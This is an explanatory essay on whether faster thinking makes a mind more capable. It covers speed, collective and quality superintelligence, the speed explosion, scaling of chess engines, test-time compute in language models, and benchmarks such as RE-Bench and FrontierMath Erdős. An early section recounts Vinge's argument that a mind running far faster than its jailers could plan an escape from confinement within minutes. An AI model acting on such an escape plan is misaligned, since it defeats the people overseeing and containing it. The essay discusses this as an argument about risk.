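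One reply is that a clerk with unlimited time doesn't need insight, because he can try every possible proof. Turing described a machine that finds all the provable formulas of a logical system by working through the proofs in order. A clerk doing the same would eventually prove every theorem that follows from the axioms. If a statement had no proof, though, he might search forever without finding that out. He would also need someone to give him the axioms. Gödel made the same exception for axioms in his letter when he considered how much of a mathematician's work a fast proof-finding machine could replace.

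The clerk can check a formal mathematical proof by following rules, but he has to test explanations of the physical world against the world itself. Deutsch points out to Pinker that in 1900 nobody would have guessed that the properties of the uranium atom offered a way to generate plenty of electricity. A clerk who wrote out every possible text would eventually write a correct account of nuclear fission, but he would also write a vast number of false ones, and without experiments he couldn't tell which was right.

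Finding a better method can matter more than any amount of speed. Aaronson gives the example of putting 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one in each, which most people see at once is impossible because there are too many pigeons. When he was writing in 2011, the usual programs for solving logical puzzles tried one arrangement after another, and mathematicians have proved that large classes of such methods need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A programmer could easily have told the computer to count the pigeons first, so the programs were slow because of the procedure they used, not because of a limit on what computers can do.

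Deutsch thinks that people can invent any explanation they need, given time and the right knowledge. Patel objected that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level in a survey of adult literacy, where people can't add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that, apart from people with brain damage, they could learn to understand it, but might first have to learn much of the culture it depends on. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

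Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power than others. He cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that the cause might be something nobody has measured, such as the way adults respond to a trait the twins share. That is possible, but he had no evidence for it, and one could propose an unmeasured cause for almost any correlation.

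Even if Deutsch is right about all of these people, his claim sets no time limit. Someone who would need 500 years to arrive at quantum theory would still count as able to explain it. So we can't use the claim to predict which explanations real people will find in the time they have, or how many more a faster mind would find.

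## Would the same mind, run faster, be a greater mind?

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished faster minds from better ones while arguing that people could not keep a superhuman machine locked up. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being confined at home by jailers who think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about 32 seconds of the jailers' time, so the prisoner could spend a decade planning an escape in about five minutes. Vinge uses the term "weakly superhuman" for a mind that is much faster than a human one but no better.

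Strong superhumanity would take more than speed. Vinge finds it hard to describe, so he asks about a dog whose mind runs very fast: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours. Vinge clearly expects the answer to be no, and he thinks people who speculate about superintelligence too often picture the weak kind, which is only faster.

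Vinge also doubts that a sped-up human mind would last. He guesses that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times normal speed, three weeks is more than 57,000 years of subjective time. He thinks a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a "repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. These guesses are untested. But the prisoner needs only a few subjective years to get out, so even if Vinge is right, weak superhumanity could be enough to defeat the jailers.

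### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom divides the possibilities into three. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarizes them:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It does best at tasks that split into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do work that other animals cannot. It need not be faster or better at the things people already do.

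Bostrom's example of speed is an emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software. In a passage reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he says that an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The world would seem almost frozen to it. Even at 10,000 times normal speed, a teacup dropped from one meter would seem to take about an hour and a quarter to land, though Bostrom says several hours.

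Bostrom thinks each of the three forms of superintelligence has its own "direct reach", meaning the tasks it is especially good at, but that all three have the same "indirect reach" because each could eventually produce the others. For instance, a fast mind could spend centuries of its own time designing a better one. That seems right if the fast mind is an engineer's but not if it is a dog's, so the claim that speed leads to quality already assumes a mind good enough to work on improving minds.

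The boundary between speed and quality is also less clear than the list suggests, because of the words "in practice". Nobody can do a thousand years of work in practice, so a fast enough human mind could do things that meet Bostrom's description of quality. To distinguish them, we have to ask whether a person could have done the same work with more time, and Deutsch claims that a person could.

The guide argues that a single fast mind could do anything a comparable group could, at least as well. Someone whose mind ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. A group does bring different knowledge and approaches to a problem, but a fast mind could try several approaches in turn. It would have to be able to think of those approaches, though, a condition the guide leaves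 out.

Groups also lose time communicating. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of machine learning, made this point in an afterthought to a 1985 essay. He wrote that two scientists working separately get about twice as much done as one, and far more if they communicate well. But they have to put everything into words. The parts of one large machine could share their contents in full detail, so he expected a machine with *n* times the processing capacity to do much more than *n* times the science.

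Readers discussing the guide disagreed about whether more thinking brings proportionately more discoveries. One had counted significant advances on four lists, in research he hadn't put online, and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He blamed the way science is organized, since nobody can read more than a small fraction of what other scientists publish. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had been made first. He had done one simple experiment, and every later one was harder. A fast mind could avoid much of the trouble with organization by working alone, but the remaining problems would be just as hard for it as for a crowd.

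### Keeping up with the world

A mind can be too slow to be useful. In *Fast Thinking*, a reply to Searle's Chinese room, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He imagines two machines running the same program, one of them built from beer cans and string and a million times slower. Both compute the same results, but only the fast one could steer a body through the real world. Dennett suggests that this difference alone could justify calling the fast machine a mind. By the same standard, Turing's clerk with his paper would fail at nearly everything people do in a day.

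Dennett argues that a mind's speed matters only relative to the speed of events. In a universe where everything that mattered happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could also run a hundred times more slowly and lose nothing. His argument therefore sets a minimum speed for each task, such as the speed a driver needs to see a pedestrian in time, but it does little to show whether going faster still has value. A mathematician who proves a theorem this year instead of next year has proved the same theorem.

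Competition removes the fixed minimum speed, because a reasoner must keep up with its fastest rival. In this setting, Sotala calculates that a 10% advantage in speed is worth more than an extra month a year, and he concludes that the faster mind would outcompete any other with equal skills and resources. The condition of equal skills is important, because a chess novice with an extra month a year to think would still lose to a grandmaster.

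Dennett worried that electronic computers might be too slow to match a brain even with the right program, and he thought it foolish to bet otherwise. He quoted an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 times more than the best parallel machines of the day. The largest supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸. As Dennett noted, the estimate could be too low if molecules inside each neuron do much of the computing, but he thought this unlikely.

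### The speed explosion

If fast minds can build faster computers, a modest advantage might grow without any further help from people. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the speed explosion and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, published in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once machines as capable as people do the work, they finish the first doubling in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals add up to four years:

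2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

Speed would therefore pass every finite limit within four years. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule this out, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and dropped the argument based on hardware trends.

Chalmers credits the original argument to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Solomonoff's equations, however, are about the number of researchers and the price of computing, and not about how fast each researcher thinks:

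dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here *c* is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and *x* is how much computing a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers, and *A* is a constant that makes *x* double every four years if the community stays the same size. More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more machine researchers. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to a tenth of the human community, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years.

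Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid near it. He still expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He recognized that his weakest assumption was that the price of computing would keep falling, because past declines had depended on a series of new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits.

Yudkowsky's version is also fragile because, as Sotala notes, the computers take time to build physically. If that took six months for each generation, however fast the designers thought, speed could never double more than once every six months. Ten doublings would take about nine years instead of just under four. The machine would still end up about a thousand times faster, which is startling, but the explosion would have become steady exponential growth.

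Chalmers assumes that making a machine faster, with no other change, doesn't make it more intelligent. To get an explosion in both speed and intelligence, he supposes that each new machine is twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machine would be about 1,000 times faster but only 2.6 times more intelligent. The gain in intelligence would come entirely from the 10% improvements, and the extra speed would only make them arrive sooner.

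His assumption is questionable because elsewhere in the paper he measures intelligence entirely by a system's outputs and its dispositions to produce them. A faster system produces different outputs by any given deadline, as Dennett's two machines do, and most intelligence tests have deadlines. A behavioral measure can therefore separate speed from intelligence only if it has no time limit.

### How fast are today's machines?

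Language models are fast by human standards, but nowhere near 10,000 times faster than people. A realistic rate for a large commercial model is about 100 tokens a second, or about 4,500 words a minute, though this varies with the model, the hardware and the number of users. People speak at about 150 words a minute and read silently at about 240, so a model at this rate writes about 30 times faster than a person talks and nearly 20 times faster than a person reads.

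The comparison with speech overstates the model's speed when most of its tokens are chain of thought. At 100 tokens per second, a user waits 100 seconds for the model to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a short answer. But the comparison understates the model's advantage in composing text, because people speak much faster than they compose, and few could write a sound 4,500-word essay in a day. A model also takes in text faster than it produces it. The whole prompt is available at the start, so the computer can process its tokens in parallel, but it has to generate new tokens one at a time because each depends on the one before.

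Some people object that machines can't get much faster because processor clock rates have almost stopped rising. In 2002, Intel sold a chip that ran at three billion cycles a second, and the fastest ordinary processors now run at about twice that. If the rate had doubled every two years, it would now be about 4,000 times what it was in 2002. Computers have improved mainly by doing more in parallel, which, as Sotala points out, may not speed up a mind whose steps depend on one another.

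This is a good objection to the original speed explosion, which needed each generation of chips to run faster than the last. It is weaker as an argument that artificial minds must stay close to human speed, because existing chips are already far faster than neurons. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), assumes that transistors would have to switch a thousand times in a row to do the work of one neural spike. On that assumption, a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person, since transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most about a hundred times.

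That figure is based on what physics allows, and it assumes circuits built specially for human-style thinking, which nobody knows how to design. When a present-day model writes 100 tokens a second on a processor running at two billion cycles a second, each token takes 20 million cycles. Much of that time is spent fetching the model's billions of stored numbers from memory, so models could run much faster without a faster clock.

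Better procedures can also save steps. Sotala cites a benchmark in production planning on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. So a reasoner could become much faster at the same clock rate if someone found a shorter way to do the same thinking.

### Making the same mistake sooner

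A mind running a thousand times faster could remove random slips by repeating its steps, as Turing's clerk did, and would hardly notice the delay. But repetition can't correct a firmly held false belief, such as that 7 × 8 is 54, because the mind would make the same mistake each time.

The same goes for faults of judgment. Someone who looks only for evidence that supports her theory will collect a thousand times as much of it if she works a thousand times faster. She may become more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

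A fast mind can find some of its systematic mistakes if it has more than one way of getting an answer. The clerk could add seven eights together, get 56 and notice the conflict. That takes extra time, which he now has, and a willingness to revise his belief when the answers conflict. Experiments can expose mistakes in a theory in the same way. Speed therefore helps correct systematic mistakes only in a mind that already checks itself.

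### What the dog lacks

Vinge's dog thinks fast but has at least two handicaps. It may be unable to form the ideas that a human insight requires, however long it lives. It also has no good way to build on the many things it learns from experience, because it can't write down a discovery, criticize it the next day or pass it on to a younger dog as a starting point.

Dogs have existed for well over ten thousand years, and the hundreds of millions alive today together live a thousand years every couple of minutes. No dog has worked out multiplication. This doesn't show whether the obstacle is the kind of mind a dog has or the lack of time to build on what it learns, because those lives run in parallel and each puppy starts almost from scratch.

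People without a store of earlier ideas do not look so different from Vinge's sped-up dog. For most of the time that people have had modern brains, they had no writing or written arithmetic, and their tools often improved little in a thousand years. A sped-up human from that period, alone for a thousand years with nothing to write on, might also have gained little insight. Ideas began to accumulate much faster once people could record them and argue about one another's records.

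Natural selection is an even better test, because it involves no thinking. It produces variations, keeps those that survive and builds on them, and over a few billion years it has produced eyes and human brains. Vinge says that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could, by trying out possibilities in their heads. He expects machines that simulate possibilities much faster still to differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. In that passage, he treats a large enough gain in speed as a change in kind.

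The dog example shows that a thousand years of thinking can be worth very little to a mind that can't store, criticize and build on its own ideas. A human-equivalent mind can do all three, so there is much more reason to expect it to make progress with the extra years. The example therefore doesn't rule out speed turning into quality. It also leaves open whether people lack something that no amount of time would supply, as the dog may.

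### When search looks like insight

A machine can sometimes make up for poor judgment by trying far more possibilities. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A strong player might find a move by understanding the position, while the computer could find the same move by calculating what followed from it and from the alternatives. Someone reading the list of moves afterward couldn't tell which method had found it.

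Fast search works in chess because the rules define every legal move and checkmate is easy to recognize. Deep Blue also relied on chess experts, who had helped its programmers decide what makes an unfinished position good. A physicist looking for a new theory has no list of legal theories and often can't tell a good one from a bad one without an experiment.

Even where search works, the possibilities multiply so quickly that extra speed soon adds little. A chess position typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that examines all of them needs about 35 times as many steps to look one move further ahead. Running it a million times faster lets it look only about four moves further, counting each player's turn separately. Skipping lines that can't affect the result can roughly double that gain. Better judgment about which lines to ignore can help more than a faster computer.

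Search also cannot go beyond the options it starts with, however fast it runs. A program that searches chess moves will not suggest offering a tired opponent a draw unless someone has included draw offers among its options. Similarly, a dog that could try every sequence of barking, digging and fetching would not arrive at multiplication.

A simple calculation separates the two cases. Suppose a mind has a one-in-a-million chance, in each hour of thinking, of hitting on a certain idea, and would recognize it at once. Its chance of finding the idea within *N* hours is

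1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

If a mind has an independent one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem in each hour of thought, it has a 63% chance of solving it within a million hours, or about 114 years. Running a million times faster, it would have the same chance within one hour, and anyone watching would call the result a flash of insight. But if its chance in each hour of thought is zero, running it faster doesn't help.

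Over an ordinary lifetime, a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem looks much the same as no chance. Someone who has worked on a problem for forty years without success can't tell from that alone whether she needed more time or a different mind.

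## How much does more thinking time improve the answer?

The benefit of faster reasoning depends on how quickly the work grows as problems get bigger. The table shows how much larger a problem a reasoner could handle in the same time if it ran a million times faster.

| Task | Steps for size n | What a millionfold speed-up buys |
|---|---|---|
| Looking through a list of n names | n | A list a million times longer |
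| Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method | n² | Numbers with a thousand times as many digits |
| Solving n linear equations in n unknowns by elimination | about n³ | A hundred times as many equations |
| Checking a truth table for n statements | 2ⁿ | 20 more statements |
| Searching all chess moves n half-moves ahead | 35ⁿ | About 4 more half-moves |
| The same search with ideal pruning | about √(35ⁿ) | About 8 more half-moves |

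A half-move is one player's turn. Once a program has found one reply that makes a move a blunder, pruning lets it reject the move without looking at the other replies. If it always tried the best move first, it would examine only about the square root of the full number of positions.

The rows describe methods, and a better method can do much more with the same speed-up. Stockfish is a chess program that plays far better than any person. According to *Useful data*, a collection of test results from the Stockfish project, version 17 examined 309 positions to reach a depth of seven half-moves from the start of the game, and about 357 million to reach 49. A little over a million times as much work added 42 half-moves of depth, while a full search would have gained four. Stockfish gets this deep by giving up early on lines that look bad, so it doesn't search every line to that depth and can miss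 a good move that looks bad at first. Version 10 needed 338 times as many positions as version 17 to reach depth 49.

### Chess programs with more time

Looking further ahead helps a chess player only if it leads to better moves. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead predicts a score of about 64% and a 200-point lead about 76%, with a draw counting as half a win.

In one of the Stockfish project's older tests, a copy of the program with eight minutes per game played 1,000 games against a copy with one minute. Both also got a little extra time for each move. The slower copy won 561 games, lost 5 and drew the rest, a lead of 218 Elo points. Eight times the time is three doublings, so each doubling added about 73 points. When the faster copy had only ten seconds per game, the project's results imply a gain of about 131 points per doubling.

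The more time a program already has, the less it gains from extra time. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, an analysis of more than 110,000 games, found the same trend. Each doubling of the positions searched added fewer points than the one before, until further doublings added almost none. This flattening is the least certain part of the result, because only a few hundred of the games used the largest searches.

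Draws may hide some of the benefit of extra thinking time in chess. In a 2026 forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says that doubling a program's speed used to add about 70 Elo points but now adds almost nothing for the best programs. He guesses that it would add more if chess had no draws. If two programs both play well enough to draw, extra time can't improve the score.

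The Stockfish project's data allow a rough test of this idea. The project matched version 17 against version 14, first with equal time and then with version 14 given four times as long. From ordinary openings, the extra time was worth about 49 points per doubling in ten-second games and 26 in one-minute games. When the project repeated the matches from openings that favor one side, which makes draws less common, the extra time was worth 62 points per doubling in the short games and 38 in the longer ones. Draws therefore explain part of the decline, but the gain still fell by more than a third when they were rarer.

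Better software still helped when there was more time. Version 14 needed about six times as long as version 17 to play equally well in the ten-second games, and about 16 times as long in the one-minute games. Computer Chess Index (2026) dates the two versions to July 2021 and September 2024, so about three years of work on the program improved its play as much as running it about six to 16 times faster would have.

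### Grandmasters with less time

Strong human chess players lose surprisingly little accuracy when they have to play faster. Chabris and Hearst (2003) counted grandmasters' blunders in games at different speeds. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* gives their figures as 5.02 per 1,000 moves in classical games and 6.85 in rapid games, which allow much less time. At 40 moves a game, that is about one blunder in every five classical games and one in every three or four rapid games. Playing without sight of the board raised the rate only a little further, to 7.63.

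Psychologists disagree about what such figures mean. A chess player can find a move quickly by recognizing a familiar pattern, or slowly by working out what would follow. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied a top grandmaster who played about six strong opponents at once and so had much less time for each move. His rating was only slightly lower than in tournament play, which they took as evidence that he relied mainly on recognition.

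The grandmaster was Garry Kasparov, and "slightly" meant about 100 points. That loss looks small on the scale of all chess players but is very large among the best. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) point out in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* that it would have taken Kasparov from first place in the world to about tenth. By the time they wrote, the same loss would have put the best player at around sixtieth.

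Van Harreveld and his co-authors also tested the recognition theory with games from an internet chess server and with world championship matches. If strong players owe their advantage mostly to quick recognition, they should keep it when time is short. In both sets of games, the difference in skill between two players predicted the result less well as the time limits got tighter. The researchers conclude that slow thinking matters at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. But fast games also contain more accidents, such as running out of time in a winning position, which would bring results closer to chance even if skill were all recognition.

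Comparing quick moves with slow ones in ordinary games doesn't reliably measure the benefit of time, because people think longest about the hardest positions. Slow moves can then look worse even if the extra thought improved them. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2022) say it is still an open question whether fast or slow decisions are better. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan found that the difficulty of a position can predict mistakes better than the player's skill or the time available, according to Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* (2016). They could estimate difficulty from just the proportion of available moves that were blunders.

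How much extra time helps also depends on the kind of position. Raab et al. found that chess players' intuitive choices were no worse overall than their deliberate ones, but that time pressure hurt players especially in tactical positions, where the right move depends on calculating a short, forced sequence exactly. We would expect this if people use extra time mainly to calculate, since many positions don't require calculation.

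### Training in place of searching

A player can also do some of the thinking before the game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training and search trade off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks by having them play against themselves, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. During a game, the network picks out promising moves and a search program explores the positions that could follow.

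Ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the searching. For example, a program that had to examine 150 positions before each move could then examine only ten. With enough training, it needed almost no search.

The result surprised Jones, who had expected search to need much less computation than training for the same improvement. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might arise. But training has to be done only once, so it becomes more efficient if the program will play many games.

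A program with twice as much computing as its rival won about two-thirds of the time. Suppose two players draw random numbers, one for each unit of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws also has a two-thirds chance of winning. Jones suggests that programs might similarly be picking the best from a pool of strategies, but accepts that the match may be a coincidence.

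Performance also improved smoothly. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, perhaps because a program had found a key insight, but it never did. He notes that this could be peculiar to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relationship between the amount of computing and playing strength in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago.

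The gains end at perfect play, which Jones's best programs reached or came very close to on the 9 × 9 board. Programs can improve more on larger boards, but each increase in board size, such as from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9, multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. If that trend continued, a millionfold increase in computing would extend perfect play from 9 × 9 to about 16 × 16.

### One long attempt or many short ones

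OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, made thinking time central to improving language models. OpenAI had trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), the company reported that o1 averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad with one attempt at each question, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an earlier model without this training. Each time OpenAI multiplied the thinking time by the same factor, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount.

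OpenAI also used extra computation to make many separate attempts at each problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the score from 74% to 83%. Generating 1,000 answers and choosing among them with a trained scoring program raised it to 93%. A thousand times as much computation removed about three-quarters of the errors, which is worthwhile if the answer is important enough to justify the extra computation.

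How well repeated attempts work depends on how the reasoner chooses among the results. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. In ten independent attempts, the right answer has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, and a reliable checker would find it. But a majority vote would usually choose the wrong answer, and more attempts would make that more likely. So repetition helps most where checking is easy, as with formal proofs.

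### Steps that have to wait their turn

Many short attempts can't always replace one long one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different blanks at the same time. In a hard one, each blank may depend on others, so extra people would mostly have to wait. A large set of easy puzzles can take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra people would speed up only the easy set.

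A calculation that looks serial can sometimes be done in parallel. Adding a million numbers in order takes 999,999 steps, each depending on the one before. But half a million helpers could add the numbers in pairs, keep adding the results in pairs, and finish in 20 rounds. Computer scientists count a problem as parallel if it can be solved in a number of rounds that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the problem's size, using a number of processors that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size itself. Liu and colleagues call any other problem inherently serial.

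One example is Rule 110, which starts with a row of cells that are each on or off. Whether a cell is on in the next row depends only on itself and its two neighbors, so eight rules cover every case. Yet there is no known general shortcut to a distant row, so anyone who wants the thousandth row has to work through the rows before it. The claim that no efficient shortcut exists rests on an assumption that most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved.

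The distinction explains why a chain of thought can help a language model. Most such models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can handle many numbers in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before producing a token. Merrill and Sabharwal proved limits on what such a network can compute in one pass. They also proved that a chain of thought extends those limits, because the model can use each token it writes in the next pass. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore give it a thousand passes in sequence. A thousand copies of the model writing one token each would make as many passes, but none could build on another's result.

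A network can make up for having too few layers by being wider, but in general it may have to be exponentially wider, which can make it as impractical as Aaronson's table of every possible conversation.

Liu and colleagues admit that their hypothesis has limits. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though most cases that come up in practice have shortcuts. A parallel method may also give an approximate answer that is good enough. For problems like the largest truth tables, the main obstacle is the total amount of work, whether or not it can be done in parallel.

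In chess, running more processors in parallel gives most of the benefit of more thinking time. In the Stockfish test where eight times as much time added 218 points, eight processors running for the original time added 179, about 82% as much. The project's later measurements suggest that this share rises in longer games, presumably because there are more lines of play to divide among the processors.

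### When longer thinking makes the answer worse

Extra thinking can also lead a reasoner away from an answer it already had. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which language models do worse when they think longer. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and has to work out how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned at length. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

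The Opus 4 result is stronger evidence than the DeepSeek R1 result that the extra thinking caused the errors. For Opus 4, the researchers found the drop even when they set the thinking budget themselves. R1's steep drop appeared only when they let the model decide how long to think, asked each question five times and compared the shorter answers with the longer ones. This comparison keeps the question the same, which comparisons of fast and slow chess moves usually don't. But a model may write more because it is already confused, in which case the extra thinking didn't cause the error.

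The chains of thought suggest what went wrong. Models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant statements and tried to use them. Trying to use everything in a question is a good habit in most exams, where questions rarely include irrelevant information. Familiar wording also led to errors. When the counting question resembled a famous paradox, OpenAI's o3 did better after the researchers added more distractions, perhaps because the distractions hid the resemblance.

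Other tasks gave mixed results. When models had to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led some of them to abandon sensible assumptions and rely on misleading clues, but a few worked examples largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, longer answers were usually less accurate when models chose their own length, while a larger reasoning budget helped some models and made no clear difference to others. Gema and colleagues found no decline on standard arithmetic tests. They designed their own tasks to expose failures, so the results show that more thinking can hurt, but not how often it does in ordinary use. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

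Training can change how a model uses extra thinking. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model that answers questions about sound recordings. Its accuracy fell sharply with longer reasoning until it was trained with rewards for good reasoning as well as correct answers. Longer reasoning then improved its accuracy, up to a peak of 76.5%. A version also trained with a penalty for wasted thinking did slightly better, reaching 77.1% at its best length of only 35 to 40 tokens, or about two sentences.

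### People and AI agents given the same hours

Extra time helped human experts more than AI agents on RE-Bench (Wijk and colleagues, 2024), a test from the research organization METR with seven open-ended tasks in AI research, such as making a piece of code run faster. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both had two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

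The agents could write and test code much faster than people, so they had usually made most of their progress before a person had become familiar with the problem. But they gained less from the hours after that. Their two-hour scores were therefore a poor guide to how they would compare with people over longer periods. The experts came out ahead in the later results, which is more striking because the agents had written and tested far more code in the same number of hours.

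The agents in RE-Bench used models from 2024. By 2026, the best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's test was choosing experiments about as well as human specialists. But that test limited the computing time for the experiments, not the time people or models spent thinking, so it isn't a direct repeat of RE-Bench.

### Unsolved problems at $300 each

Researchers can limit how much a model spends on an unsolved problem, even though they can't compare it with people who already know the answer. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures posed or popularized by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and a proof checker verified every step. Each model had one attempt per conjecture,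 with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. One success took 15 hours and cost $218, and the other took 16 hours and cost $247. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, for $405. The testers didn't count that result because they had set Astra's spending limit using another model's prices, before OpenAI published Astra's, which turned out to be about twice as high.

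Erdős made the third conjecture in 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. Powers of two have this property: 1, 2, 4 and 8, for example, give 16 different totals, counting zero for choosing nothing. The largest of the first n powers of two is half of 2ⁿ. Some other sets of n numbers were known to have a smaller largest member, but Erdős conjectured that it could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

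The testers then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures at a total cost of more than $220,000. The original run had cost about $20,000, so Astra resolved two and a half times as many conjectures for roughly eleven times the money. These figures don't isolate the effect of extra thinking, because the testers also varied the setup and spent some of the money on conjectures Astra had already resolved.

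The repeated attempts reveal more about the role of luck:

| Conjecture | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| #1 (from 1931) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| #548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| #571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

A single attempt is a poor guide to how much thinking a problem requires. The same model's most expensive solution of #74 cost almost six times as much as its cheapest. The six solutions contained three distinct arguments, so some of the difference may come from which approach the model tried. But the two disproofs of #1 used essentially the same argument, and one still cost more than three times as much as the other.

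Most of the conjectures remained unsolved. Astra made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 unsolved conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed. If its average chance of success had been 2% per attempt, there would have been only about a 3% chance that every attempt would fail. Repeating the same kind of attempt would thus have been a very inefficient way to make progress on those problems, although longer attempts might have solved some of them.

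Some of the cost was for writing proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof that filled 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it used a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that it couldn't write out in Lean within the budget.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from a single release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. Astra had not resolved twelve of the 17 in the earlier tests, and at least five of those twelve had remained unsolved after two or more complete attempts. Those failures showed that Astra was unlikely to succeed at that budget, but not that the problems needed a fundamentally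 different kind of mind. The new solutions didn't follow the benchmark's fixed budget, so they can't show how much of the progress came from longer thinking and how much from better methods.

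## What limits the gain from speed and precision?

A language model needs only a computer to try to prove a conjecture, but most projects also include steps that faster thinking can't shorten. Suppose a biology project takes nine months of reasoning and calculation and one month of waiting for cells to grow. If the reasoning ran a million times faster, the nine months would shrink to about 24 seconds, but the cells would still take a month to grow, so the whole project would be only ten times faster.

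The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share *f* of a job runs *n* times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

The table shows how much faster the whole job gets.

| Share of the job that speeds up | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
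| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

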